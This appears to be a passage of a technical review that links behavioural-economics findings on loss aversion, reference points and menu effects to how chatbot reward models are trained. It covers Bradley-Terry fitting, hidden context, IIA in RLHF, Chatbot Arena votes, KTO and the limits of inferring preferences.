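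The comparison is informative for only eight drivers. For the seven with the most shifts, none of up to 20,000 random data sets fitted either model, so Blow and Crawford could not measure closeness. Another six had ten shifts or fewer, and ordinary utility theory fitted all but one of them perfectly. Of the remaining eight, the model with targets for both hours and earnings did better for five, and ordinary utility theory did better for three. This is weak support for the model with targets, since a fair coin lands heads at least five times in eight about 36% of the time. However, ordinary theory exactly fitted two of the three drivers for whom it did better, so a more flexible model could not have improved on it for those two.

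Across all 21 drivers, targets for both hours and earnings improved the score by only 0.029 on average (p = 0.58). Targets for earnings alone, the original idea, made it slightly worse, and hours targets based on the previous shift made it significantly worse. The results also depend on how the wage is defined. Blow and Crawford divided earnings by time spent driving, excluding time spent waiting for passengers. If they had counted waiting as work, no driver's choices could have contradicted ordinary utility theory, and the test would have been uninformative.

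### How much a model predicts and how much it could have fitted

Selten's approach requires the analyst to know which data sets fit a model exactly, but nobody knows this for most formulas in use. Two newer measures use approximate fit instead.

Completeness measures how much of the predictable variation in behaviour a model captures. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan applied it to 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers as good as a lottery. No model that sees only the lottery can predict every answer, because different students gave different answers for the same one. The fair comparison is with the best possible prediction, which the researchers approximate with machine learning:

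completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone values a lottery at its average payoff. If this rule has an error of 100, the best possible prediction has an error of 40 and the model has an error of 43, then the model removes 57 of the 60 points of error that could be removed, and its completeness is 95%. Prospect theory reaches about 95% on a set of 25 lotteries.

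Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, asked how impressive prospect theory's fit to real choices is. They generated many random sets of certainty equivalents, requiring only that better lotteries get higher values, and fitted prospect theory to each. A model's restrictiveness is the average, over these invented data sets, of its error divided by the naive rule's error. It is 0 for a model that can fit everything and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive rule. Prospect theory was not very restrictive. Although it has only three parameters, it also fitted the invented data quite well, so it would have achieved a good part of its success even if real people had behaved quite differently.

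The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to flexibility. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), restrictiveness ranges from 0.28 to 0.92 across versions of prospect theory and a theory of disappointment aversion, and differs widely between versions with the same number of parameters. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that a version of prospect theory with only the two probability-weighting parameters predicted real answers nearly as well as the three-parameter version and was much more restrictive. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) compared the two-parameter version with AI methods, including large language models that predicted the values directly or by writing and running code. The two-parameter version was almost as complete as these methods and far more restrictive.

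This is good evidence that people distort probabilities in a regular way, but it has no bearing on loss aversion. The students' lotteries never mixed gains with losses, so the three parameters don't include λ.

Restrictiveness also depends on what the analyst may adjust. A theory with all its parameters fixed in advance makes one prediction for each lottery, so it is as restrictive as a theory can be, whatever its formula. A theory loses most of this restrictiveness if the analyst has to estimate λ afresh for each person, task and week.

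### Ten thousand choice problems

To test how well theories of choice predict decisions, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online choices between gambles in nearly 10,000 problems for *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*. They expressed these theories as neural networks with different restrictions. In the strictest, the network could learn only the shape of a utility function and had to multiply utilities by probabilities. In a looser one, it could also learn how to weight the probabilities, as in prospect theory. In the loosest, it could use all the information about both gambles together, so the value of one gamble could depend on the other.

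With enough data, the least constrained neural network predicted held-out problems best. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that predicted nearly as well. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and the pair of gambles on offer determines how much each one counts. This result is a problem for any theory in which people value each gamble separately, including prospect theory. It fits better with theories in which a gamble's value depends on the alternative, such as salience theory, though it doesn't single out salience theory among them.

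But the networks predicted what share of people would choose each gamble, and those shares can depend on the menu even if no individual's preferences do, as in the soft-drink example. The success of context-dependent networks therefore does not show that individuals have context-dependent preferences.

Held-out problems are also a mild test, because they come from the same experiment, with the same kind of participants and the same way of generating gambles. In *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested how well such networks transfer between this data set and a laboratory study. They found that the online participants split closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly better. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added random error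 to it. The original networks had apparently learned, in part, the online participants' inattention rather than their preferences.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares how well models predict certainty equivalents across many data sets. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted better within a data set, but expected utility and prospect theory predicted better when fitted on one data set and tested on another. A flexible method can fit patterns peculiar to one group of people or one set of lotteries, which makes its predictions worse elsewhere.

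Fudenberg and colleagues found a related problem with models of demand. They simulated shoppers choosing between products and fitted three versions of the logit model. The two more flexible versions matched the products' market shares better than the simplest one, but predicted the effect of a price change on those shares no better. A close fit to past sales therefore does not guarantee that a model can tell a shop what will happen if it raises the price of a mug.

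The evidence on prediction therefore supports models that include context but limit how flexibly they represent it. Models without context leave predictable behaviour unexplained, but those with the most freedom to represent it generalise worst.

### Measuring the same person twice

If λ describes a stable tendency, two estimates for the same person should be similar. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer, 2012) estimated prospect theory's parameters for 86 people twice, a month apart. The average parameters hardly changed, but a third of the individuals had significantly different parameters the second time.

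Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer did something similar on a larger scale in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), surveying American adults twice, several months apart. Their method chooses each question based on a person's previous answers, to learn as much as possible from a few questions. The resulting estimates were more stable over time than those from the usual lists of choices, but a person's λ in one survey still only roughly predicted their λ in the next.

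Error in the estimates makes people look less stable than they are. If everyone's true λ stays fixed and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between the two estimates is

variance of true λ / (variance of true λ + variance of error)

When estimation errors vary as much as people do, the correlation between first and later estimates is only 0.5, even if nobody has changed. Better questions produced more stable estimates, which suggests that much of the instability is error of this kind. Zeisberger and colleagues add that the parameters can compensate for one another. A person whose estimated λ rises while her value function straightens may make nearly the same choices as before. A fairer test would be whether her first set of parameters still predicts her later choices.

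On present evidence, a person's λ seems moderately stable within one kind of task but much less stable across tasks. The correlation between λ for lotteries and λ for work is only 0.09.

### Changing λ by changing the stakes

Retests normally repeat the same questions. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, instead varied the amounts between groups. Participants accepted or rejected a series of 50-50 gambles between winning one amount and losing another. Some saw gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20. Others saw equal ranges, or a wider range for losses. The estimates of λ showed loss aversion in the first group, roughly none when the ranges were equal, and the reverse of loss aversion when losses had the wider range.

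Walasek and Stewart had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling. In this theory, people have no fixed scale for money and judge an amount by how it ranks among similar amounts they remember. If gains are spread evenly up to 40 dollars, a gain of 10 beats a quarter of them. If losses are spread evenly up to 20, a loss of 10 is worse than half of them, so it weighs twice as much as the gain. In general,

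λ = largest gain / largest loss

and swapping the two ranges lowers λ from 2 to 0.5. Researchers often use gains about twice as large as the losses, because they expect people to reject most other gambles. In a well-known brain-imaging study from 2007, Sabrina Tom and colleagues used gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20, and the median λ was 1.93. Decision by sampling would produce that number without any general aversion to losses, though so would ordinary loss aversion.

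Quentin André and Bart de Langhe (2021) objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different gambles in each group. If the model is even slightly wrong, different gambles can give different estimates for the same person. Suppose someone accepts a gamble whenever the gain exceeds the loss by at least $5. She needs to win about $15 to risk $10, which suggests a λ of 1.5, and about $25 to risk $20, which suggests a λ of 1.25, though her rule has not changed. When André and de Langhe used only the gambles that every group had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

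In their reply, Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart acknowledged this result but pointed out that the groups accepted those shared gambles at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also found that λ is a poor summary of choices to accept or reject. Even when they divided a large, balanced set of gambles at random, the estimate from one half did not hold for the other.

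The dispute gives more reason to doubt λ than either side's original argument did. People who faced the same gamble chose differently depending on what else they had seen, so a function of the gamble alone cannot describe their choices. What they had seen may have changed how they weigh losses or how willing they are to accept any gamble, but λ estimated in this way is too unreliable to tell which.

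In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2022) suggest why recent stakes should matter. They assume that people perceive amounts of money with some error and that, because the brain has limited capacity, it perceives the most common amounts most precisely. In one experiment, people's willingness to take a risk responded more sharply to changes in a payoff when payoffs of that size had come up often. In another, people took more risks after the experimenters made large payoffs more frequent, apparently because a gamble's upside now seemed larger.

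Frydman and Jin also asked participants which of two numbers was larger. People answered faster and more accurately for numbers they had seen more often. The task doesn't depend on taste or attitudes to risk, so this result supports the idea that perception adapts. It doesn't establish that perception explains everything Walasek and Stewart found, since they varied the ranges of gains and losses separately.

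### Whether the rule of adaptation is the stable function

A defender of stable preferences can accept all of this and say that the analyst has looked for stability in the wrong place. If λ changes with recent stakes in a lawful way, that law is a function from context to choice, with the history of payoffs as part of f. Decision by sampling, in its simplest form, has no parameter to fit. It predicts a person's λ exactly from a record of what she has seen, so it would be easy to prove wrong.

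This is a good reply in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what people see. Elsewhere it requires an unusual amount of data, because the mug owner has seen prices, wages and bills all her life, and the rule doesn't specify which of them she compares a gamble with or how quickly she forgets them. Suppose she sees 50 gambles with gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20, and then 50 more with the ranges swapped. If she remembers only the last 50, her λ is 0.5. If she remembers all 100 equally well, a gain and a loss of the same amount look equally large to her, and her λ is 1. An analyst who can choose the length of her memory after seeing her choices can explain any λ in between.

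This is the same problem as the free reference point, except that the free input is a history instead of a single number. The remedy is again to fix the inputs before looking at the choices. An experimenter could use one switch between ranges to estimate how fast people adapt, then predict their choices after the next switch. The gambles offered just before and just after each switch should be identical, so that any change in behaviour must come from the history. If people differ in how fast they adapt, each person's speed becomes another parameter, and it would need to pass the same retests that λ has only partly passed.

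Most records of choices list the options, what the person picked, and sometimes the order in which she saw the options, but not what she had seen earlier that day. An analyst with such a record cannot distinguish a person whose λ has changed from one whose rule is constant but whose recent experience has changed, even though the two would behave differently the next time the stakes changed.

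## Choosing what a learned reward takes as input

Chatbot developers train reward models on records at least as sparse as these. A typical record contains a prompt x, two answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. A reward model learns from many such records to give a score r(x, y) to any answer y to any prompt x, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it cannot vary with anything else that affected the person's choice.

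### Fitting scores to pairs of answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

If three people in four prefer y, the two scores should differ by ln 3, or about 1.10. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −ln P(preferred answer over rejected answer). This penalty is large when the network assigns a low probability to the choice a person made. Only differences between scores matter, so raising the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount does not change the probabilities.

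*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out when scores can reproduce a set of choice frequencies exactly. With three answers, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. When the odds do not multiply in this way, the fitted scores give the closest probabilities the Bradley-Terry model allows, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the records. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1, and all three pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives the three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

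### The mug without its owner

Now suppose the records compare a mug with sums of money but omit whether the person choosing already owned the mug. At any price between 3.33 and 7.50, owners prefer the mug and buyers prefer the money, so their labels contradict each other.

If half the labels come from owners, the mug should have the same score as both 4 dollars and 7 dollars. But given a choice between 4 dollars and 7 dollars, everyone takes the 7. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them.

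| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dollars over the mug | 50% | 68% |
| The mug over 4 dollars | 50% | 68% |
| 7 dollars over 4 dollars | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, including the one about a choice on which everybody agreed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing input hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that if every pair is equally common and data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being chosen over another option. The learned value of the mug therefore depends partly on who supplies the labels. Suppose the options are the mug and every whole-dollar sum from 1 to 10. If half the labels come from owners, the mug ranks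 between 5 and 6 dollars. If owners supply 70% of the labels, it ranks between 6 and 7 dollars, even though nobody's valuation of it has changed.

Adding the reference point as a third input removes the contradiction. The reward model can then score the mug above 5 dollars for someone who holds the mug and below 5 dollars for someone who holds the money. A developer could do this without a new formula by adding "I own this mug" to the prompt, but the obstacle is that nobody recorded whether the person owned the mug. The effects of the other answers are harder to include, because r(x, y) gives an answer the same score whatever the person compared it with.

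### What each choice model requires

The models in the earlier sections differ in what a reward would need to take as input to match them.

| Choice model | Required inputs | Why a fixed score for each outcome is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Known reference point | The outcome and the reference point | An owner asks 7.50 for a mug that she would buy only for 3.33 |
| Expectations with personal equilibrium | The outcome, the person's prior beliefs, and a rule for choosing among equilibria | At 6 dollars, she buys the mug if she expected to and otherwise doesn't |
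| Expectations, choice-acclimating version | The whole lottery, with a value that is not linear in its probabilities | The possibility of a better result makes a worse one more disappointing |
| Salience | The payoffs of all options in each state, and the states' probabilities | A payoff's weight depends on what the other options would have paid |
| Menu dependence | The whole menu | A decoy can change which of two mugs she picks |

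The second row is the most demanding. To match the model of Kőszegi and Rabin, a record would have to include what the person believed before the choice. If she expected the choice, the reward model would also need a rule for determining which plan she had settled on.

The choice-acclimating version needs no information about the person's history, but it requires a reward that scores each lottery as a whole. In reinforcement learning, developers usually score individual outcomes and train a system to maximize the average score. Mixing two options with the same average score then leaves the average unchanged, so no scores for individual outcomes can reproduce the mug owner's aversion to mixing two gambles that she values equally. A chatbot's reward model could in principle learn to score whole lotteries if each answer describes a complete bet.

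In salience models, choices can depend on how the lotteries' payoffs are correlated. A reward that scores each lottery separately cannot represent that correlation, even if it takes a full description of each lottery as input.

### Training on more than two answers

Developers sometimes ask people to choose from several answers instead of two, which yields more information from each question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this practice in *RLHF and IIA*. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer menus is the ordinary logit model, which assumes IIA. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that guesses someone's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" get equal scores. If "feline", a synonym for "cat", is added, the model predicts that each word will get a third of the choices, but dog lovers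 would still choose "dog" and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

The same assumption can reverse a learned preference. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and each question offers two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers get 30% of choices each, and the less popular one gets 40%. A reward model that matches these shares scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. The model would have scored the popular kind higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41, if it had been trained on pairs with one answer of each kind.

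The problem is worse when the chatbot tends to give the popular kind of answer, because more of the answers on each menu are then of that kind and they split the vote. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the level of support at which the ranking reverses. If the chatbot gives the popular kind of answer 80% of the time and each question offers four answers, the formula implies that the popular kind loses unless more than about 66% of people prefer it. As the number of answers per question grows, this threshold approaches 80%.

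They also trained real reward models on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more detail. GPT-4 also stood in for the human annotators, instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time whether it saw two answers or four. When each training question came with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. When each came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. The three GPT-4 answers had split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

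This experiment used a single prompt, simulated annotators and a lopsided menu, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Xu and colleagues say the problem is not pronounced in the usual procedure of fitting a reward model to pairs. Every dog lover and cat lover has a fixed ranking, as in the soft-drink example, so the failure can occur even when no one's preferences depend on the menu. Giving the reward model the whole menu, as Zhang and colleagues do, would improve its predictions here, but so would modelling two types of people.

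Some training methods go wrong even when people compare only two answers at a time. One method that Xu and colleagues examine scores each answer by the chatbot's own probability of giving it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and there are 10 ways to phrase the first and 100 ways to phrase the second. To match people's choices, each phrasing of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other. The popular idea then has a total weight of 15 against the other's 100, so the chatbot expresses it only 13% of the time. Longer answers usually have more equivalent phrasings, so this method would also favour length.

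Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons can also depend on which options the developers include. In the mug example with half the labels from owners, the learned reward ranks the mug between 5 and 6 dollars when the options are whole-dollar amounts, but between 4.50 and 5 dollars when 3.50 and 4.50 are added. Both new amounts fall in the range where owners and buyers disagree, which changes the Borda counts. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a requirement that rules out a similar effect. If the data give the true frequency with which each answer beats each other answer, adding a copy of an existing answer should not change the learned reward. Voting theorists require only that a copy not change the winner, but a chatbot's training uses the scores of all the answers.

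Another extension lets people reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives rejection a score of zero, so a positive score means that an answer is acceptable, and scores still rank answers against each other. The threshold for acceptance works a little like a reference point, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two people with different expectations. The model also still assumes IIA.

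### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test whether one score per model is enough.

They expected it to fail for near-copies, such as two versions of one model. A voter who dislikes bulleted lists will mark down both versions equally if both use them, so the vote turns on the few details that differ. Against an unrelated model, the voter's tastes matter more and make the result harder to predict from the scores. For a given gap in scores, votes between near-copies should therefore be more one-sided. To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues add a multiplier k to the usual formula:

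log-odds that model i beats model j = k × (score of i − score of j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimate it for three kinds of relatives, leaving out ties.

| Pair | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

Votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as single scores imply. When the scores predict that the better version will win 70% of votes, it wins about 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

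The pattern is fairly robust. It persisted when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for each week and when they counted ties, though counting ties lowered the multiplier for versions to 1.21. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave results in the same direction. Similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, which fits the idea that shared features cancel out.

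The effect hardly matters for the leaderboard. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for relatedness moved no model by more than three places. It matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version is better than the old one. More flexible choice models, which had to learn which pairs were unusual from the votes alone, gained almost nothing on new votes and did worse on new pairs. A correction with only six extra parameters did better, mostly because it predicted ties better. When Bakshi and colleagues fixed the correction in advance and applied it to later models, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds of winning.

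Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot show whether a third answer changes the odds between the other two. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four other models made 138,400 judgments, each choosing the best answer from a menu of two or three. Suppose a menu contains answers from model S and an unrelated model T, and the third answer comes from either a sibling of S or another unrelated model about as strong as the sibling. IIA implies that the odds of T against S are the same in both cases. If the sibling takes votes mostly from S because their answers are similar, the odds should be higher when the sibling is present.

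The odds were about 10% higher when choices were pooled over all prompts (a shift of 0.10 in the log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.16). When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Pooling can create a shift because siblings tend to do well on the same prompts, where the added sibling takes many votes from S. T gets most of its votes on prompts where both siblings do badly, so the extra answer makes little difference there.

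A reward model scores answers to a given prompt, so the smaller figure is the more relevant one. Bakshi and colleagues say the Arena result only suggests a hypothesis about reward models. Developers often ask people to compare two answers from the same chatbot, which are about as similar as answers get. If votes on such pairs are unusually decisive, a single formula for all pairs will give a wrong estimate of how much better the preferred answer is. In a set of human judgments on summaries, the multiplier for two samples from the same model was 1.17, but only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training reward models. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

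If the hypothesis is right, a reward model would need both answers as input, or at least a measure of how similar they are. Even then, no individual voter's preferences might depend on the pair, because voters with different tastes for features that siblings share could produce the same pattern. The Arena votes are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Keeping preferences fixed while their weights change

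If context were an unrestricted input, the reward could change in any way between contexts, so a developer would need to observe many choices in each one. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) restricts how context can affect the reward. In its example, a robot carries things around a kitchen. The robot's distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off, but the robot should stay well away when the stove is hot. The person cares about safety equally in both cases, but the heat changes how much distance contributes to safety.

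Their reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features:

R = θ₁φ₁′ + θ₂φ₂′ + …

Each calibrated feature φ′ adjusts an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, according to the situation. When the stove is cold, for example, every distance should have the same calibrated value. The weights θ represent the person's preferences and stay the same in every context.

To learn the adjustments, the robot asks which of two situations better respects one feature, and the person can answer that both respect it equally. To learn θ, it then asks which situations the person prefers overall. In simulations, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and with only 5 to 10 of these questions it was up to 15% more accurate. But the simulated people had rewards of exactly this form, so the experiments measured how much the structure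 helps when it holds, without testing whether real preferences have it.

In a study with 12 people, participants thought the calibrated features captured their wishes better than the unadjusted ones. Six of them had similar views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six had five different views. The effect of context may therefore vary between people as much as the preferences themselves.

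The mug owner's choices fit this form. Suppose the mug is always worth 5 and each dollar 1, and that losses get a weight of 3 and gains a weight of 2. If she owns the mug, selling it at price p means a weighted loss of 15 and a weighted gain of 2p, so she sells for $7.50 or more. If she is buying, the weighted gain is 10 and the weighted loss is 3p, so she pays at most $3.33. A reward with these weights keeps the values of the mug and the money fixed, and ownership changes only how much weight each gets.

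A hot stove can damage the robot, so the heat is a good reason to care more about distance, but people disagree about whether owning a mug is a good reason to value it more. The method would store both effects as changes in importance. The robot can measure the stove's temperature, but it cannot observe a person's reference point. The method also requires features that people can understand and name, and in the simulations it did not fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

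### Prospect theory in the training objective

Some training methods use the formulas of prospect theory directly, which might seem to solve the problem. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for records that label single answers as good or bad. It trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. The "outcome" of an answer is

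r = ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where the old probability comes from a reference model, usually a copy of the chatbot from before this training. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, its outcome is ln 2, or 0.69. The reference point z₀ is the average outcome over the answers that the chatbot would now give. The value of an answer is then

λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if people labelled it good
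λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people labelled it bad

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U play the role of loss aversion. Training maximizes the average value, which pushes good answers above the reference point and bad answers below it.

This works well as a training method. On a test of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% when trained with KTO, 49.5% when trained with KTO without the reference point, and 40.0% when trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs. But the procedure doesn't estimate how a person weighs gains and losses. The outcome is a change in a probability that the person never sees. The reference point comes from the two versions of the chatbot and a small batch of training examples, so it would be the same for a mug owner and a buyer, and it changes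 during training.

The method also does not learn λ from anyone's choices. Its two coefficients, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, are 1 by default, and developers adjust them to improve test scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, after correcting for the numbers of good and bad examples, it is usually best to give good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. If the coefficients described people, those people would be slightly gain-seeking. The researchers' explanation is instead that producing good answers matters more on most tests than avoiding bad ones. They also say that calling a simple formula "human-aware" does not mean it fully accounts for human behaviour.

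If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary preference records cannot reveal the reference point, because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between rewards. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and −1 and the reference point is 0, so one is a gain and the other a loss. Adding 2 to both rewards makes both answers gains, but the difference is still 2, so the model predicts the same choices. The labels therefore cannot distinguish a person who experiences one answer as a loss from a person who experiences both as gains.

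KTO leaves out prospect theory's probability weighting, on the grounds that people don't see the full range of a chatbot's possible answers. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore it. They argue that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people think those answers are, and people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They prove that a standard limit in reinforcement learning on how far one update can change the chatbot is a special case of this distortion. Their method keeps the ratio of new to old probability for each word or word fragment between 0.22 and 4.48, and regularly replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the chatbot.

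With these changes, chatbots trained on existing answers followed instructions as well as chatbots trained on new answers of their own, and training was up to six times faster. In mathematics, the method matched the usual accuracy while collecting new answers 64 times less often. The mathematics result is hard to credit to a better model of human perception, because the reward came from checking the answers' correctness and format. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is that limiting the updates and refreshing the reference model improve training regardless of how people perceive the answers. Most of the improvement in following instructions came from refreshing the reference model.

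Liu and colleagues take the shape of the distortion from experiments with money and acknowledge that it may not apply to text. They also leave open whether γ, the parameter that sets the distortion's strength, should differ between people. The method applies one assumed curve to everyone, so it cannot detect when a particular person weights probabilities differently.

Suppose 60% of the mug records come from owners who prefer the mug to 5 dollars, and 40% come from buyers who prefer the 5 dollars. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels contradict each other like this, KTO with its default settings makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the other. They consider this an advantage because real feedback contains many mistakes. But the buyers' labels are not mistakes, and a chatbot that learns to favour the mug will give buyers an answer that reflects the owners' preference.

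## Separating values from context effects in preference data

Suppose a developer did record who owned the mug, and collected enough labels to predict every choice between the mug and a sum of money. The labels would still not settle what the mug is worth to anyone. Assume, as in the Bradley-Terry model, that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in utility. With the mug owner's usual parameters, the log-odds of choosing the mug over p dollars are

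15 − 2p if she owns it
10 − 3p if she is buying it

In the running example, these numbers come from someone who values the mug at 5 and is averse to losses. But someone who values the mug at 7.50 and has a bias of 12.5 against buying things would produce the same numbers, as would someone who values it at 3.33 and has a bias of 8.33 towards keeping what she owns. These people would make the same choices equally often at every price. Their choices reveal only the combined effect of their values and the context, so more labels of the same kind cannot separate the two.

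### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the first general statement of this problem for reward learning. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation could not work out either part, because for every reward function there is a planner that turns it into exactly her behaviour.

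In most of science, a preference for simple explanations helps with such problems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- She wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and plans as badly as possible.

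Some explanations of a person's choices need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found the realistic explanation, reversing both the reward (what she wants) and the planner (how she acts on it) would give another that is about as simple and fits her behaviour equally well. An AI system that adopted the reversed explanation would work against what she wants.

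Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. They also point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. People must therefore share some assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These assumptions easily rule out that the mug owner hates mugs. They help less in deciding whether the mug is worth 3.33, 5 or 7.50 to her, because people disagree about whether her reluctance to sell is a mistake.

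### Weak preferences and weak attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out what the problem means for the pairwise labels that developers collect. In this model,

log-odds = default + attention × reward difference

The reward is how much a person would value an answer after careful thought. The default is anything that draws her to an answer regardless of its merits, such as the answer's position on the screen. Attention determines how much the difference in reward affects her choice. Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort, but assumes the formula rather than deriving it in full.

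The mug owner's choices fit the formula, even though loss aversion causes them. If the reward difference is 5 − p, her default is 5 and her multiplier is 2 when she owns the mug. When she is buying it, her default is −5 and her multiplier is 3.

Under this formula, votes may split evenly because the two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people rarely notice, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. An ordinary reward model gives the answers similar scores in both cases.

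Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of misidentifying the better of two answers, and knows the size of the difference between them but not its direction. If attention times the difference is 1, Xing's formula implies that the developer needs at least 4 labels. If attention falls to a tenth of that level, the minimum rises to 325, and with no attention, no number of labels is enough.

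Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding any real opinion, especially about values. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions rather than cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because the removed annotators may also hold different views from the rest.

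### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

A single score for each answer can reproduce the log-odds only if they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, which is the earlier rule that odds must multiply, written in logarithms. Differences between scores always meet this condition, because going around a cycle adds and subtracts each score once. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, a developer can give one answer a score of zero and score each other answer by adding the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to the zero-scored answer. All chains between the same two answers give the same total.

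Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the scores measure reward. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but people's preference for B's familiar format adds 1.5 to B's score, and attention is 1 for every pair. B's score is then 0.5 higher than A's. If each answer's format always adds the same amount to its score, the preferences won't form a cycle that reveals the mistake.

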